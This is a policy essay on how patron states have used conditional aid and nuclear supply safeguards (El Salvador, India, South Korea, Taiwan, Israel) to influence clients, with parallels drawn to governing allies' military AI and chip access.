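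In 1979 reform-minded junior officers overthrew El Salvador's government and formed a junta with civilians, but a rival faction soon took control of the army. The Carter administration made its aid conditional in order to protect the reformers and push for elections. In an interview with Good Authority, *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), Ladwig calls this "fairly successful", although Salvadorans did not elect a constituent assembly until 1982, after Carter had left office.

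Ronald Reagan's administration also wanted reform, but it opposed threatening or publicly scolding an ally. It switched to inducement, hoping that a more confident Salvadoran government would listen to advice. Congress disagreed, and from 1981 it linked aid to progress in ending human rights abuses and prosecuting the murderers of American citizens and Salvadoran civilians. The administration resisted these conditions and found ways to continue the aid, so the Salvadoran army received reassurance from the White House despite the threat from Congress.

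By 1983 the administration had accepted that inducement was failing. In September the Salvadoran air force bombed the town of Tenancingo, killing 50 civilians, and late in the year right-wing death squads stepped up their killings. Diplomats believed that the squads included army officers, according to Time's *Death threats, army setbacks*. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, warned that aid would depend on action against the squads, and he denounced them in a speech on 25 November. Five days later Reagan blocked a bill that would have put conditions on the aid (Congressional Research Service, 1983).

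Vice President George H. W. Bush cleared up the confusion in December, when he went on a secret mission to San Salvador and delivered an ultimatum about the reforms required for American aid to continue. El Salvador responded quickly. In January 1984, NZPA-Reuter's *El Salvador plans to exile more death squad officers* reported that two officers from an American list of 20 suspects had already gone abroad and that President Álvaro Magaña planned to exile three more. A CIA report that March noted that associates of Roberto D'Aubuisson, the far-right leader whom diplomats linked to the squads, had left their public posts. Congress also kept up the pressure. Before the presidential election, which the moderate José Napoleón Duarte won, senators were still resisting $93 million in emergency military aid, which critics described in Time's *Central America and now the main event* as insurance against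 a D'Aubuisson victory.

The depth of the changes is harder to judge. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, obtained two versions of a 1984 CIA memorandum on the death squads. The first, heavily redacted, suggested that the Salvadoran authorities were taking effective action. In the fuller version, the CIA judged that their efforts had made little progress and "been aimed almost exclusively at placating Washington". An undated Defense Intelligence Agency report on one round of army transfers noted that the list included few commanders and omitted a former head of the notorious Treasury Police.

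After Duarte's victory, Washington largely stopped pressing. Congress still withheld $5 million a year, a small part of the aid, over particular murder cases. Ladwig says reform stopped and political violence returned.

Washington imposed serious conditions again after November 1989, when soldiers from an American-trained battalion murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. The first Bush administration froze new orders of military equipment from August to December 1990 because the investigation was making little progress. Congress voted about $85 million in military aid for 1991 and withheld half. All the aid would stop if the Salvadoran government failed to investigate the murders properly or to seek peace, but the president could release the withheld half if, for instance, the rebels attacked civilians or acquired weapons from abroad.

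That last provision put pressure on the rebels, but it also let the army benefit from their misconduct. In January 1991, after the FMLN had shot down an American helicopter, Bush authorised the release of the money. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, says this encouraged the army to crack down so hard that it endangered the peace talks. But Bush had suspended use of the money to encourage a ceasefire, and GAO found that none of it was available by 1 April, so the army may have been reacting more to the authorisation than to the money itself. The government and the FMLN made peace in 1992.

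### How much the three cases can carry

Some historians think the Salvadoran reforms were too shallow to count as a success. Hazelton (2017), in *Take the Money and Run*, used documents from the time and interviews with participants to argue that the country's elites resisted American pressure and that the government survived by terrorising and wearing down rebels and civilians alike. Ladwig could accept most of this, because he measured whether the client did the particular thing Washington demanded. By that measure, exiling a handful of officers counts as compliance even if the army hardly changes. His finding holds up, but it shows less American control over the conduct of the war than "compliance" suggests. GAO's evidence supports this conclusion, since political killings fell substantially over the decade but convictions were rare.

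The end of the Cold War is a more serious rival explanation for the last round of conditions. *Small is Beautiful* (Ucko, 2014) argues that a decade of American aid had produced only a stalemate. The FMLN then lost Soviet support and dropped its most difficult demands. Its offensive in the capital in November 1989 persuaded many business owners that the army could not protect them, and they also depended less on the army as the economy moved away from plantation farming. These changes would have pushed the government towards a settlement whatever Congress did with the aid. But the end of the Cold War also made the American threat more believable, since Washington had less to lose if its client fell. None of these changes can explain the concessions that followed Bush's visit in 1983, when the Cold War was at one of its tensest points.

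The finding also rests on only three cases. In *The forgotten front*, a review of Ladwig's book, Fair (2019) objects that Ladwig never says which other wars he could have chosen, and that all three took place during the Cold War. All three clients relied heavily on American support to survive, so the finding may not apply to a client with money or other suppliers. Ucko counts 16 episodes in Ladwig's article on El Salvador, only three of which involved inducement. The episodes are not independent either, because each threat that Washington fails to carry out makes the next one less believable. And the client was never a single actor, since Duarte could agree to a demand that his generals then ignored.

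Selection bias may also make conditions on aid look more effective than they are. Ladwig himself observes that conditions worked when Washington pushed a client hard at a moment of weakness. If officials tend to make threats when they expect them to work, the record will overstate how well conditions work in general.

Barbara Elias used a larger dataset and reached a different conclusion about what matters most. For *Why Allies Rebel* (2020), she collected 460 requests that the United States, the Soviet Union and India made to their local partners in five wars. According to a review from the Oslo research institute PRIO, she found that when the two sides' interests diverge, the patron has significant leverage only if it could do the job itself. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Philippines, where Washington could not have appointed a defence secretary on its own. Still, it suggests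 that attaching conditions to aid will not work for every demand.

A patron can also get a client to adopt the wrong policy. In 1984 American aid officials pressed El Salvador into unpopular austerity measures, and thousands of people protested in the streets. Over the next five years the economy grew by 1 per cent. Fair criticises Ladwig for never considering in detail whether a client might have been right to think that reform would bring down its government.

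There is strong evidence that inducement fails. The experience in South Vietnam and in El Salvador during the early Reagan years is hard to interpret any other way, and it is consistent with the statistical finding that larger aid budgets did not increase cooperation. There is good evidence that conditions work when the demands are narrow and the client is weak, but little evidence that they work in other cases.

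### From exiled officers to targeting software

An American diplomat could quickly check whether most of the successful demands had been met, for example whether Magsaysay was defence secretary or a named colonel had left El Salvador. Ladwig advises patrons to ask for unambiguous, easily measured outcomes with clear deadlines. Vague demands give the client room to claim success. In 2011 Congress put conditions on all non-humanitarian aid to Pakistan, but Ladwig says they were so broad that Pakistan could always be said to be making progress.

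Some demands a patron could make about a client's AI program resemble those Quirino met. The patron could ask the client to appoint an independent inspector, publish a rule on who may approve a strike, or move a targeting system from a secretive intelligence unit to the regular command. It would soon know whether the client had complied.

The funding state would not know how the client used the software afterwards. A programmer can, for example, change one number to lower the score at which the system marks a man as a fighter. Washington had a similar problem in South Vietnam, where Diem's government built fortified villages, which are much easier to observe than software, to protect peasants from the guerrillas. For a time the program looked like a success. Only about a third of the villages provided the required security and services, but Washington was slow to realise this despite having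 thousands of advisers in the country.

The instalments used in the Philippines transfer better to AI programs. Ladwig borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a threat to end all aid is hard to believe because it would hurt both sides, but a threat to make a small cut for each small breach is believable, and the patron can show it is serious by making the first cut. Rented compute suits this method, since a patron could reduce a client's allowance for a month and then restore it. With chips that the client will own, the patron would have to spread the deliveries over several years and be willing to stop them. Rehman (2018), in a review also called *The Forgotten Front*, doubts that conditions easily survive changes of administration and quarrels between agencies, and the El Salvador case supports his doubt.

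Washington also believed that its reforms would help its clients win, whereas a limit on AI targeting may slow a client down during a war, at least in the short run. The client could therefore reasonably doubt that its patron would cut off support to enforce the limit.

Outsiders could at least see some of the results in El Salvador. Although the death squads worked in secret, they left bodies, so groups such as Americas Watch could report whether political killings were rising or falling. But counting the deaths from an air strike will not show whether software picked the target or whether anyone checked its choice.

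## Nuclear technology supplied under safeguards: India, South Korea and Taiwan

Civil nuclear trade is the closest precedent for supplying other countries with a technology that has both civilian and military uses. Suppliers have sold reactors and fuel on the condition that buyers do not use them to make bombs, and since the late 1950s international inspectors have visited many buyers to check.

A reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat and turns some of the uranium into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel. A chemical process called reprocessing separates the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. The other route to a bomb is enrichment, which concentrates the form of uranium that splits most easily. A plant that enriches uranium slightly for a power station can enrich it much further for a weapon.

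President Dwight Eisenhower promoted this trade in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The hope was that suppliers could share the technology in exchange for guarantees of peaceful use, as Choi and Lee (2024) explain in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*.

### What a supply agreement contains

In a typical agreement, the client accepts a use condition, promising to use what it receives only for peaceful purposes. It also accepts inspections, called safeguards, usually by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspectors compare the client's records with the material they find on site. The client needs the supplier's consent before it reprocesses or enriches supplied material. Many agreements also let the supplier demand its material and equipment back. Since 1978, American law has required most agreements to give the United States this right if the client explodes a nuclear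 device or ends inspections.

Under a 1956 agreement with South Korea, according to Choi and Lee, the United States supplied six kilograms of low-enriched uranium for training reactors and kept control of the leftover fuel. South Korea could not enrich or reprocess American material without American consent.

How much the client needs its supplier afterwards depends on the type of reactor. The most common type, the light-water reactor, needs fresh fuel every year or two and runs on enriched uranium, which few countries could make in the 1970s. A heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, which is much easier to obtain.

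### India: a promise without inspectors

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a heavy-water research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of the agreement, Canada paid for the design and manufacture and sent experts, while India provided the site, labour and local materials. The United States supplied the heavy water. India promised both countries that it would use their supplies peacefully.

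Neither agreement provided for outside inspectors. A separate letter about fuel, which the National Security Archive has published in summary, let India keep its own records, inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit.

The agreements also failed to define "peaceful". In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and reservoirs with nuclear explosives, which could also be used as weapons. Indian officials insisted that they were free to use the technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions. Canada learned in 1968 that India might be developing a nuclear explosive. In 1970 the United States told India in a formal note that it would not consider any explosion using CIRUS plutonium a peaceful use, and India rejected this interpretation. Canadian experts estimated that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year,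 according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called the test peaceful. Canada ended its nuclear assistance, but by then India had the reactor and a reprocessing plant, and the fuel letter already allowed for fuel elements made in India. CIRUS kept running until 2010. Canada eventually signed a new agreement with India on *Co-operation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*.

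Inspectors alone would probably not have prevented India's nuclear test. They could have reported that spent fuel was going to the reprocessing plant, but Canada and the United States already suspected what India was planning, and India openly defended its right to do it. The suppliers lacked a veto over reprocessing, an agreed definition of peaceful use, and something India still needed that they were willing to withhold.

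Suppliers had more influence before delivery than after it. In 1963 India turned down French reactors that came without safeguards and chose American ones for its Tarapur power station, accepting partial safeguards that included inspections. The Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* attributes the choice to a favourable loan from the US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods.

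### South Korea: stopping a plant before it existed

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee began to doubt that the United States would defend his country and started a secret nuclear weapons program. American officials noticed the program in 1974, when they learned that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The plant was small, but in a year of uninterrupted operation it could have produced 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki, according to Burr (2017) in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*.

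By August 1975 the United States had secured South Korea's agreement to an American veto over the reprocessing of spent fuel from American-supplied reactors. South Korea had also ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it offered to let American inspectors into the French reprocessing plant. The Americans refused the offer. *The Failed Plan* (Han, 2023) found that State Department officials thought such commitments could be "paper assurances", because a government that had the plant could throw out the inspectors and keep the plutonium. The officials wanted South Korea to have no plant at all, which they could check fairly easily by satellite or through diplomats.

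In October 1975 South Korea refused to cancel its planned reprocessing plant. The next month, *Korean Reprocessing* (Habib and Lord, 1975), written by two senior State Department officials, proposed a tougher threat. If South Korea went ahead, Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, the country's second American-built power reactor, and future nuclear cooperation would suffer. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending private nuclear trade or threatening the security relationship. They believed that South Korea was partly bluffing and that it expected Washington to back down.

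Habib and Lord also recognised that the United States would have less leverage if South Korea could turn to other suppliers, so Washington sought those suppliers' cooperation. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a heavy-water reactor, refused to complete the sale unless South Korea gave up the French plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). French officials said they would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided that the French company recovered its costs. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing then held up approval of the project. The United States had something to offer him because he wanted American help with France's own ballistic missiles.

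By December South Korean officials were asking how much nuclear help they would get if they cancelled the reprocessing plant. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, suspected that they wanted to secure American commitments while only postponing the plant. In the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), he told the embassy that Washington preferred South Korea to say it would abandon the plant before American officials described the help in detail. Similar conditions had worked in the Philippines.

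South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. That was premature, because Park suspended the weapons program only in December 1976, after more American pressure, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

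### Reactors or protection?

Historians disagree about what changed Park's mind. Han credits the offer of cooperation on nuclear energy. Several other scholars, including Lyong Choi in earlier work and Alexander Lanoszka, credit America's renewed military commitment. Han objects that these scholars show only that the commitment and Park's retreat happened at about the same time, a fair criticism that also applies to Han's own explanation. Choi and Lee put more weight on France, arguing that South Korea gave up once it saw that Giscard would not deliver.

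The documents partly support the reactor explanation, since the explicit threats concerned loans and nuclear cooperation. But Park had good reason to think that more was at stake. In August 1975 the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told him that a Korean effort to acquire nuclear weapons was "the only thing that could undermine the political relationship". Habib and Lord also wanted to tell the South Koreans that cancellation was important to the relationship as a whole. In a July memo published by the Wilson Center, the White House aides Jan Lodal and David Elliott had already noted a difficulty with the State Department's approach, which they said "implicitly assumes" that the defence relationship could be kept apart from the nuclear dispute.

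The loan was probably easier to use as a threat than the alliance, even though South Korea probably had more at stake in the alliance. Threatening to withdraw American protection would also have given Park a stronger reason to want a bomb. He said publicly in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. In terms of the compliance inequality, threatening to abandon South Korea would have increased its loss from complying as well as its loss from defiance, while threatening to withhold a reactor loan increased only the loss from defiance.

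A new agreement in 2015 loosened the decades-old restrictions on South Korea. It recognised South Korean research into a form of reprocessing and allowed the country to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, according to Park Robyug (2025), in *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*. By then South Korea was a major nuclear exporter itself and could bargain for better terms.

### Taiwan: the same promise several times

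Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same model as CIRUS. In 1972 American intelligence estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Not everybody in Taipei wanted a bomb. The physicist Ta-you Wu had talked President Chiang Kai-shek out of a Defence Ministry plan to produce plutonium in 1967, and some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

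*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) shows that Washington repeatedly had to confront Taiwan about its nuclear activities. In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister told visiting American experts that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. In 1976 the Americans had conclusive evidence of a secret effort to acquire the technology, and Taiwan promised to stop all reprocessing work. Early in 1977 an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the safeguards did not cover, though nobody found any fuel missing.

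The Carter administration now demanded more than a promise. It told Taiwan to suspend the reactor, transfer all its plutonium to the United States, place every nuclear facility under the terms of their bilateral agreement, and stop any work that could help make a nuclear explosive. Taiwan shut down the reactor and its "hot laboratory", which could have produced small quantities of plutonium. Most of the institute's staff heard that the shutdown was for routine maintenance. The following year, another American team found signs of secret enrichment work, and Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, had to give a new assurance.

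Washington let the reactor restart under stricter terms. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, defected to the United States. He had been passing information to the CIA, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials then found that Taiwan had another hot laboratory. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but Washington made it dismantle the laboratory and close the reactor permanently.

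Washington could threaten to stop supplying Taiwan with nuclear technology. The 1973 visitors warned that continued work on reprocessing would endanger American nuclear cooperation, and in 1977 Taiwan was still discussing the licence for its first power reactor with Washington. The security relationship also gave American officials access that they did not have in India. Burr argues that Washington could send inspection teams because it was Taiwan's protector. Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

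The United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan eight years before 1988, so a formal guarantee cannot explain Taiwan's compliance that year. But Taiwan still needed American weapons and political support, so its compliance does not show that nuclear supply alone was enough. The end of the treaty may even have strengthened the case for a bomb. The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, had warned in 1977 that Taiwan's view of its security would probably affect its nuclear decisions.

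### Whether civil assistance spreads the bomb

India's test suggests that peaceful nuclear aid is dangerous, and Matthew Fuhrmann's statistical study of more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 supports that view. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programs and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that civil assistance trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper and therefore more tempting.

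In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2017) looked instead at countries that were building or running reactors to generate electricity. They were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue weapons, those with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to get them.

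Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but thinks two political effects offset this. Other governments are more likely to detect a weapons program when the client has a nuclear energy program, because the client buys from foreign companies, builds large facilities and usually accepts inspectors. The energy program also gives the client more to lose from sanctions. South Korea fits this argument well, since threatening the Kori-2 loan was useful only because South Korea wanted the reactor.

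The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, including those for research, while Miller counted power programs. CIRUS and the Taiwanese reactor were research reactors, which produced plutonium without making the client's electricity supply depend on foreign fuel. Fuhrmann's result may also partly reflect governments that already wanted a bomb and signed agreements to get help with it. Miller's result is limited because so few countries have pursued nuclear weapons that a real effect could fail to reach statistical significance. Miller also describes the evidence for the two political effects as preliminary.

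Scholars also dispute whether threats from a patron restrain its allies. Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 study of West Germany argues that American protection alone was not enough to restrain it. American officials had to threaten to withdraw that protection, and the threat worked because West Germany depended on American forces. Miller (2014) argues more broadly in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred other countries from starting weapons programs but have failed to stop programs already under way. Governments with the most to lose from sanctions do not start programs, so Washington mainly sanctions isolated regimes that can withstand them.

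If Miller is right, a list of failed sanctions will understate a patron's leverage, while the counterinsurgency cases may overstate it. But it is hard to prove that a threat prevented a nuclear weapons program, since many countries had other reasons not to want a bomb.

### How far the comparison with chips goes

A power station eventually stops if it cannot get fuel, but delivered chips keep working for years, more like the CIRUS reactor, which ran for decades after Canadian support ended. Rented compute is more like fuel, because a supplier can withhold it.

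This difference matters less than it seems, because Washington threatened the loan for South Korea's next reactor, not the fuel supply for its existing ones. If a government plans to keep building data centres for ten years, its patron could similarly threaten to withhold chips it has not yet delivered. The threat would be weaker if another supplier were willing to sell, as France was at first. Miller cites research suggesting that competition between nuclear suppliers can lower their export standards, and competition between chip suppliers might have the same effect.

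Inspection is a more serious problem. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods, weigh material and calculate how much plutonium a reactor should have produced, so they can tell if some is missing. Inspectors could also count chips, and several proposals would track their location, but neither method would reveal what the chips were computing. The same data centre could train a model to forecast harvests one week and a model to select targets the next. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the code, the data or detailed logs, which a defence ministry would probably withhold.

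Washington could also oppose a reprocessing plant while helping South Korea generate electricity, because the plant is separate from a power station and State Department officials believed that South Korea had no economic need for one. Military AI has no obvious equivalent to the reprocessing plant, because developers can train military and civilian models on the same chips in the same building. A patron could forbid the client's armed forces to use the data centre, but a civilian company could train a model there and give it to them. Unlike a country that ships its plutonium abroad, a client that returned a model could keep a copy.

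Disputes like the one over India's "peaceful" explosion are likely to arise over AI. A client could describe software that chooses targets for a missile strike as defensive if the strike was meant to prevent an attack. The patron would do better to define the forbidden uses before delivery, while it can still refuse to supply the software.

Washington also asked South Korea and Taiwan for something simpler than most limits on military AI. It wanted neither to have a bomb, but it often wants allies to use AI in war and might object only to particular uses. South Korean officials resented American pressure because Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant. An ally asked to restrict its targeting software could make a similar complaint about the patron's own armed forces.

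## Israel: American military aid and American cloud services

Israel has received more American aid since the Second World War than any other country, about $174 billion before adjusting for inflation. It writes much of its own military software, so the US government did not supply the AI targeting systems that have caused the most controversy in Gaza. American companies do rent storage and computing power to the Israeli military, on terms they negotiated directly with Israel.

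### What Washington pays for

In 2016 the United States pledged Israel $38 billion for fiscal years 2019 to 2028. Of this, $33 billion is Foreign Military Financing (grants for buying weapons) and $5 billion is for missile defence. The pledge is not legally binding, and Congress votes on the money each year. Congress has generally provided the pledged amount, and more in wartime. In 2024 the total reached $12.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025).

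Israel depends on the United States more than one would expect from the grants, which equal only about 14 per cent of its defence budget. Almost all its fighter aircraft are American and need American parts. Israel must also spend most of the grant money in the United States, and its right to spend some of it at home ends in 2028.

Unlike the conditional instalments used in the Philippines, Israel's regular grant is a lump sum, which Congress has required the administration to hand over early in the fiscal year since 1991. The money then earns interest for Israel in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank. The administration can still delay a particular weapon, but it has lost the easiest way to withhold the money.

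The missile defence money supports systems that the two countries develop or build together, including Iron Dome, David's Sling and Arrow. Iron Dome's software works out which incoming rockets threaten a protected area, and the system fires only at those, under human supervision. The United States has spent more than $6 billion on Iron Dome, so it does fund automated targeting, though the targets are rockets.

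Washington could in principle also use licences for advanced chips to set conditions on Israel. The United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies have been able to buy these chips without a licence since July 2026, but Israel does not have that status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

### The deal for the years after 2028

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told The Economist in January 2026 that he wanted to "taper off" military aid within ten years, as the advocacy group Democratic Majority for Israel (2026) noted. In early November, President Trump announced that the two leaders had agreed to end the aid by the close of 2026. The announcement surprised the Israeli officials negotiating the next agreement.

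i24NEWS's *US military aid to Israel set to be halved in 2028* (2026) summarised a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that those negotiators were working on a slower plan. The United States would provide $16.5 billion in grants over five years, reducing them gradually until they ended in 2033, and would pay more than the present $500 million a year towards missile defence. The headline is a little misleading, because the total would halve but the annual average would stay at $3.3 billion. Both governments hoped to finish before a Democratic majority took over Congress in January 2027, but as of 9 November they had announced no final agreement.

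Israel would still depend on American supplies without the grants. The Quincy Institute's *The Disappearing Aid Check* (2026) argues that phasing them out would not end American military assistance. However, Washington might lose one of its legal tools. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026), some human rights restrictions would still cover weapons that Israel bought with its own money, but the Leahy law might not, because of how the executive branch interprets it.

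### What American law lets Washington forbid

The Arms Export Control Act allows the United States to sell weapons for certain purposes, including "legitimate self-defense". A buyer may not use them for anything else without the president's consent. If it does, the president or Congress can stop further sales and deliveries. A 1952 agreement also limits Israel to defensive uses. But the Act does not explicitly require buyers to follow the laws of war, and "self-defense" can be interpreted about as broadly as the "peaceful" uses that India promised for its Canadian reactor.

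Under the same Act, American officials must conduct end-use monitoring, checking that buyers use weapons only as intended. Sales agreements made since late 1999 must give the United States the right to verify credible reports of misuse.

The Leahy law bars American assistance to a foreign army or police unit if American officials have credible information that the unit has grossly violated human rights, unless its government is taking effective steps to punish those responsible. American officials often cannot tell in advance which Israeli unit will get a shipment, so Israel has agreed in writing not to give American assistance to any unit on a list from the State Department.

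As of May 2025, there was no public record that the department had ever given Israel such a list. The department had concluded that some Israeli units had committed gross violations, but left them eligible because it judged that Israel was dealing with the problem. Some former State Department officials argued that the department would not have accepted the same steps from other governments. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, denied that there was a double standard.

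President Biden added a broader condition in February 2024 with National Security Memorandum 20. Governments receiving American weapons had to give "credible and reliable" written assurances that they would follow international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily block humanitarian aid. Israel gave its assurances in March. In May, administration officials reported that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its legal obligations or with best practice for protecting civilians, according to a copy of their report that an advocacy group posted online. The officials still accepted Israel's assurances as credible, so deliveries could continue. Trump's national security adviser rescinded the memorandum in February 2025.

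None of these measures was written with AI in mind. The Arms Export Control Act covers American military software, so Washington could use it to limit a targeting program that an American arms company had built for Israel. It does not cover a program written by Israeli soldiers, or ordinary commercial services such as data storage and translation, which are not weapons. The Leahy law looks more promising because officials could put an intelligence unit on the list, but the unit could still rent American servers with Israeli money.

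Washington's best legal means of influencing how Israel uses targeting software is the terms of sale for American bombs. If a program selects a house as a target and an American bomb destroys it, American officials can object to how Israel used the bomb without knowing anything about the program. They would have to find fault with the strike itself, though. An officer's approval of targets in a few seconds may be alarming, but that alone would not obviously violate any term of sale.

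The F-35 fighter is an exception because Washington controls its software. Only the US government and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, have access to the aircraft's code, and Israel may not alter it. Israel has added its own electronics and weapons on the condition that Americans do the coding. This gives Washington a say in what the aircraft can carry, but Israeli commanders still decide where it flies and what it attacks.

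### Cluster munitions in 1982, heavy bombs in 2024

Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Israel had agreed to limits on how it would use American cluster munitions. After it fired them into populated parts of Lebanon in 1982, the Reagan administration suspended further shipments for six years. The suspension came too late to prevent that use and could not affect the munitions Israel already had.

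It also did not change Israel's behaviour permanently. In 2006 Israel again used cluster munitions in Lebanon, some made in America and some in Israel, and the State Department told Congress that Israel might have broken its agreements. The use of these weapons was fairly easy to detect in both wars because unexploded bomblets stay on the ground for investigators to find, whereas targeting software leaves no comparable evidence.

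In 2024, as Israel prepared to attack Rafah, a city in southern Gaza crowded with displaced people, the Biden administration wanted a credible plan to protect civilians first. In early May Biden threatened on television to withhold weapons for an assault on population centres, and his administration paused a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs. Israel went into Rafah anyway. Blinken later argued that the operation had been more restrained than originally planned, so the pressure may have had some effect, though he had an obvious interest in thinking so.

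The threat was weak for several reasons. The administration soon released the smaller bombs, and in August it notified Congress of more than $20 billion in possible arms sales to Israel, including up to 50 F-15 fighters. The House had already passed a bill, 224 to 187, that would have barred the president from using certain funds to withhold weapons. Netanyahu complained publicly about the delays, much as the clients in Spindel's study of loyalty coercion did. He could also wait for the American election, and Trump released the 1,800 heavy bombs in late January 2025, almost nine months after Biden stopped them.

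By then Israel was also reducing its need for American bombs. It had been cheaper to buy bombs with American grants than to make them, but in January 2025 the Defence Ministry hired the Israeli company Elbit Systems to make heavy bombs and set up a plant for raw materials. Netanyahu had called for more independence in munitions in March 2024, before Biden's pause, so the pause cannot have been the only reason, though it may have encouraged him.

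A narrower demand was more successful. On 1 April 2024 Israel killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. Three days later Biden told Netanyahu that American policy would depend on immediate steps to protect civilians and aid workers. Within hours Israel announced that it would open another aid crossing into Gaza, a step outsiders could verify. In October the American secretaries of state and defense sent Israel a longer list of demands about aid, with a 30-day deadline. When the deadline passed, the State Department said it had not found Israel in violation of American law, and the United States kept sending weapons.

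Congress had tried an automatic penalty two decades earlier. A 2003 law offered Israel $9 billion in loan guarantees, which let it borrow more cheaply, but cut them by the amount Israel spent on settlements in the territories it occupied in 1967. Washington deducted $289.5 million in the first year and $795.8 million in 2005. This was close to the small, believable punishment that Schelling recommended, yet Israel kept building. It evidently valued the settlements more than the guarantees, and it has not borrowed under the program since 2005.

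### A veto over resale

The United States has much firmer control when Israel wants to sell weapons to other countries. Countries need American approval before transferring American military equipment to anyone not covered by the original sale, and the United States also has a say over exports of missile defence systems it helped develop. In 2023 it approved Israel's sale of David's Sling to Finland and a $4.3 billion sale of Arrow 3 to Germany.

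Washington has also stopped Israeli arms sales. In 2000 it opposed Israel's plan to sell airborne radar to China, and a few years later it opposed a plan to upgrade Chinese attack drones. Apparently because of this pressure, Israel gave up its formal defence ties with China and set up an agency to control its own arms exports. In 2005 the United States and Israel signed an agreement to be open with each other about defence exports.

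These demands were much easier to enforce than a limit on bombing. A sale of radar aircraft takes years, involves a foreign buyer and is hard to hide, so Washington can object before anything leaves the country. Israel also loses a contract by complying, whereas a restriction on fighting in Gaza affects what its government regards as national survival. The veto gives Washington no say over how Israel itself uses a system, so Israel can fire Arrow 3 without the American consent it needed to sell it to Germany.

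### Targeting software in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers to describe a system called Lavender. It reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. The officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. A third, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man had gone home, where his family was likely to be.

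The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. The officers were anonymous, but several described the same practices in detail. The military's description of the rules could be accurate even if officers under pressure rushed the checks.

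White House spokesman John Kirby said that month that the United States was looking into the report. The Congressional Research Service's chronology of American attempts to influence Israel's conduct of the war up to May 2025 covers bombs, bulldozers, rifles, food deliveries and the attack on Rafah, but includes no demand about how Israel used software to choose targets. American officials may have raised the subject privately, but they never publicly made any support conditional on it. A general objection to AI targeting would have been awkward, since the American military uses an AI system called Maven to help find its own targets.

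Israel built its own AI targeting systems, but its military reportedly used American cloud services alongside them. According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the military used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to process intercepted communications, which it could then check against the targeting systems.

### How Microsoft cut off an intelligence unit

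Microsoft's terms of service cover some military uses that American arms law does not. They prohibit customers from using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians, and its AI rules require human oversight and prohibit unlawful harm to people. According to Microsoft (2025), these terms apply to Israel's Defence Ministry as they do to any other customer.

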